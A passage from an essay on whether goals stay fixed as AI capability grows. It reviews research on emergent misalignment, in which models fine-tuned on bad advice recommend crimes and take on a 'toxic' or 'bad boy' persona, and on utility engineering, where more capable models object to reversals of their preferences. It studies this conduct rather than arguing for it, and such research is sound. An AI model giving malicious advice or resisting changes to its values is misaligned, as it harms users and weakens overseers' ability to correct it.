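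The same experiments show that a model's dispositions are linked. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o recommended robbing banks, which nobody had trained it to do. If it had a separate setting for each value, the training should have affected only its advice about cars.

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened a feature they call the "toxic persona". Artificially strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made its answers malicious, and weakening it in the misaligned copies made them behave better. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4o had learned from its training text what nasty characters are like, and that the bad advice taught it to act like one.

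Other work fits this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant internal structure before any fine-tuning on bad data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

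If this is right, a model's world model does influence its values, though not in the way the objection describes. The concepts a model already has affect what it learns from a set of examples. A model with no concept of a villain could learn to give bad advice about cars without becoming villainous in general. Training models with different concepts toward the same goal might therefore give them different values.

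This is a problem for designers, but it doesn't show that capability favours any particular values. The same model can act as a villain or as a helpful assistant, and switching between the two may take little training. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with only 200 benign examples.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason for caution about such quick reversals. They found that some of what looked like a change of values depended on how long the answers in their training data were. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. At first, just 40 examples of good advice seemed to undo the misalignment, and the second round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the answers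 similar in length, most of the apparent rapid reversal disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

Another limitation of these studies is that researchers changed a model's behaviour directly and checked whether its capability stayed the same, whereas the objection is that an increase in capability can change a goal. The results therefore provide little evidence about (d), the claim that an agent's goal stays the same as its capability grows.

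### Do stronger models want different things?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences of 23 language models of widely varying ability. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and repeatedly asked the models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer with only A or B. They were asked each question with the options in both orders, to allow for any bias towards one position.

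They then looked for a utility function that would explain each model's choices. Since the answers varied, they gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which indicates how much the utility fluctuates. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²))

where Φ converts the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

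A utility function fitted the preferences of more capable models better. Those preferences also formed cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) less often, in under 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. Taylor's argument from bounded rationality predicts that an agent's preferences will become more consistent in form in this way.

The content of the preferences also varied with capability, as more capable models had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because large models learn from much the same text. If so, the similarity doesn't support diagonality, the view that final goals converge as intelligence increases. A better test would compare equally capable models trained on very different texts.

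Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models about futures in which their own preferences had reversed. The more capable models tended to object more strongly to reversals of their stronger preferences. This resembles goal-content integrity, Bostrom's idea that an agent has a reason to protect its present goals. But the models were only ranking descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not show present-day models actively resisting changes to their values.

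Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's preferences fairly easily. They simulated a citizens' assembly and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give each answer about as often as the assembly's members did. On test questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open-ended questions, it still chose its own highest-utility option nearly as often as before (30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6%). This suggests the fine-tuning changed what the model preferred more than how often it acted on its preferences, but the experiment covered only one small model and did not test capability in general.

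The comparison across models has the same weakness as a survey of 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds on a single day. The survey would show that the age groups hold different opinions, but not that anyone had changed their mind. To test (d), researchers have to follow one system as it learns.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) track the values that language models express during post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant. They found that different methods of training on people's preferences produce different values even from the same data, so we can't predict a model's values from its training examples alone. But post-training is meant to shape how a model responds to people, so a change in values at this stage doesn't show that learning about the world would cause one.

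### Goal, concept or answer?

Suppose a model has always refused to help anyone treat animals cruelly, but after further training it gives instructions for boiling a lobster alive. Any of three changes could produce the same instructions. The model's goals may no longer include animal welfare, its concept of an animal may no longer include lobsters, or it may have started answering by imitating an old cookbook.

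Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on misalignment often fails to rule out less dramatic explanations than a real internal goal. The same behaviour can come from an ambiguous instruction, role-play, or a habit such as always finishing the task. They also found that measurements of misalignment are fragile. When they gave the same answers to automated judges with different settings, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on harmless but unusual material also produced some misaligned answers, at a rate of 5.9% with unpopular tastes in art and 4.5% with toilet humour.

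A harmless dataset probably couldn't account for the strongest effects. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates between 16.67% and 35% after fine-tuning on bad data, and very few misaligned responses after fine-tuning on good data. But it also found that the bad data strengthened features connected with sarcasm and role-play and weakened those connected with being an assistant, as we would expect if the model had started playing a different character.

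An AI agent that plays a villain while it has access to someone's bank account can do real damage, so role-play may not be a reassuring explanation. But whether the model is role-playing matters for orthogonality, because an actor who plays a murderer hasn't acquired a new final goal. To tell whether the model has, we would need to know whether it kept pursuing the villain's aims in many different situations, including ones where dropping the part would have been easier.

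Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, by rewarding it for incorrect responses. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. This is some evidence against a changed concept of good advice, because a model that sincerely believed its bad advice was good would not need such a persona.

Mazeika and colleagues' forced-choice results can also be interpreted in more than one way. They calculated that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, but they note that it may deny valuing people differently by country if someone asks it directly. The denial may be polite, and the pattern of choices may reveal what the model really values. Or many one-letter answers, given with no option to refuse, may reveal associations between words that have little influence on what the model would do. Mazeika and colleagues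 could predict the utilities from the larger models' internal activity, which suggests that the preferences aren't just noise but doesn't show that they would guide the model's actions when something was at stake.

### An experiment that would test the objection

To test the objection directly, researchers would have to improve an agent's understanding of the world without training its goal, then check whether the goal had changed. A simple version of this test could be based on the route planner.

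1. **Train the goal.** Train a neural network to drive around a simulated town using as little fuel as possible. At this stage every car runs only on petrol, so "least petrol" and "least energy" always recommend the same route.
2. **Record the old standard.** Find out how the agent handles unclear cases it can already represent, such as petrol that leaks out or that it puts in someone else's car. Its choices may show what it was trying to save.
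3. **Improve the world model.** Let it watch hybrid cars and train it only to predict how much petrol and electricity they will use. Give it no rewards at this stage, because a reward could teach it a new goal.
4. **Include a comparison.** Give a second copy the same amount of prediction training on facts that fit its old concepts, such as new roads and traffic jams. Any training can disturb a network, so only a difference between the two copies would count.
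5. **Test the choices.** Put both copies in hybrid cars and offer them routes where saving petrol and saving energy conflict. Check separately that the first copy predicts better than before, and that it can tell petrol from electricity when nothing depends on the answer.

If the first copy consistently kept saving whatever its earlier choices had favoured, that would support (d). If it switched to something else while the second copy did not, that would be evidence of value drift caused by a better world model. If the earlier choices favoured neither petrol nor energy, the result would show how the agent resolves an ambiguity, but not whether its goal had changed.

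Researchers should also repeat the experiment with many networks started from different random settings. If nearly all of them reinterpreted "fuel" the same way, people could plan for the reinterpretation even though it wasn't what they had asked for. Repeating the experiment with a goal about temperature, which should have a natural latent, would help to test (c), the claim that no goal is harder to combine with capability than another. If the temperature goal survived new physics much more often than the fuel goal survived hybrid cars, some goals would be harder to keep than others.

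None of the studies described here runs this experiment. Gröger and colleagues measure concepts but not goals, Domingues and colleagues change behaviour while trying to keep capability fixed, and Mazeika and colleagues compare models that differ in many ways besides capability. A positive result in a simulated town would not show how often real systems encounter changes as awkward as the one from petrol to hybrid cars.
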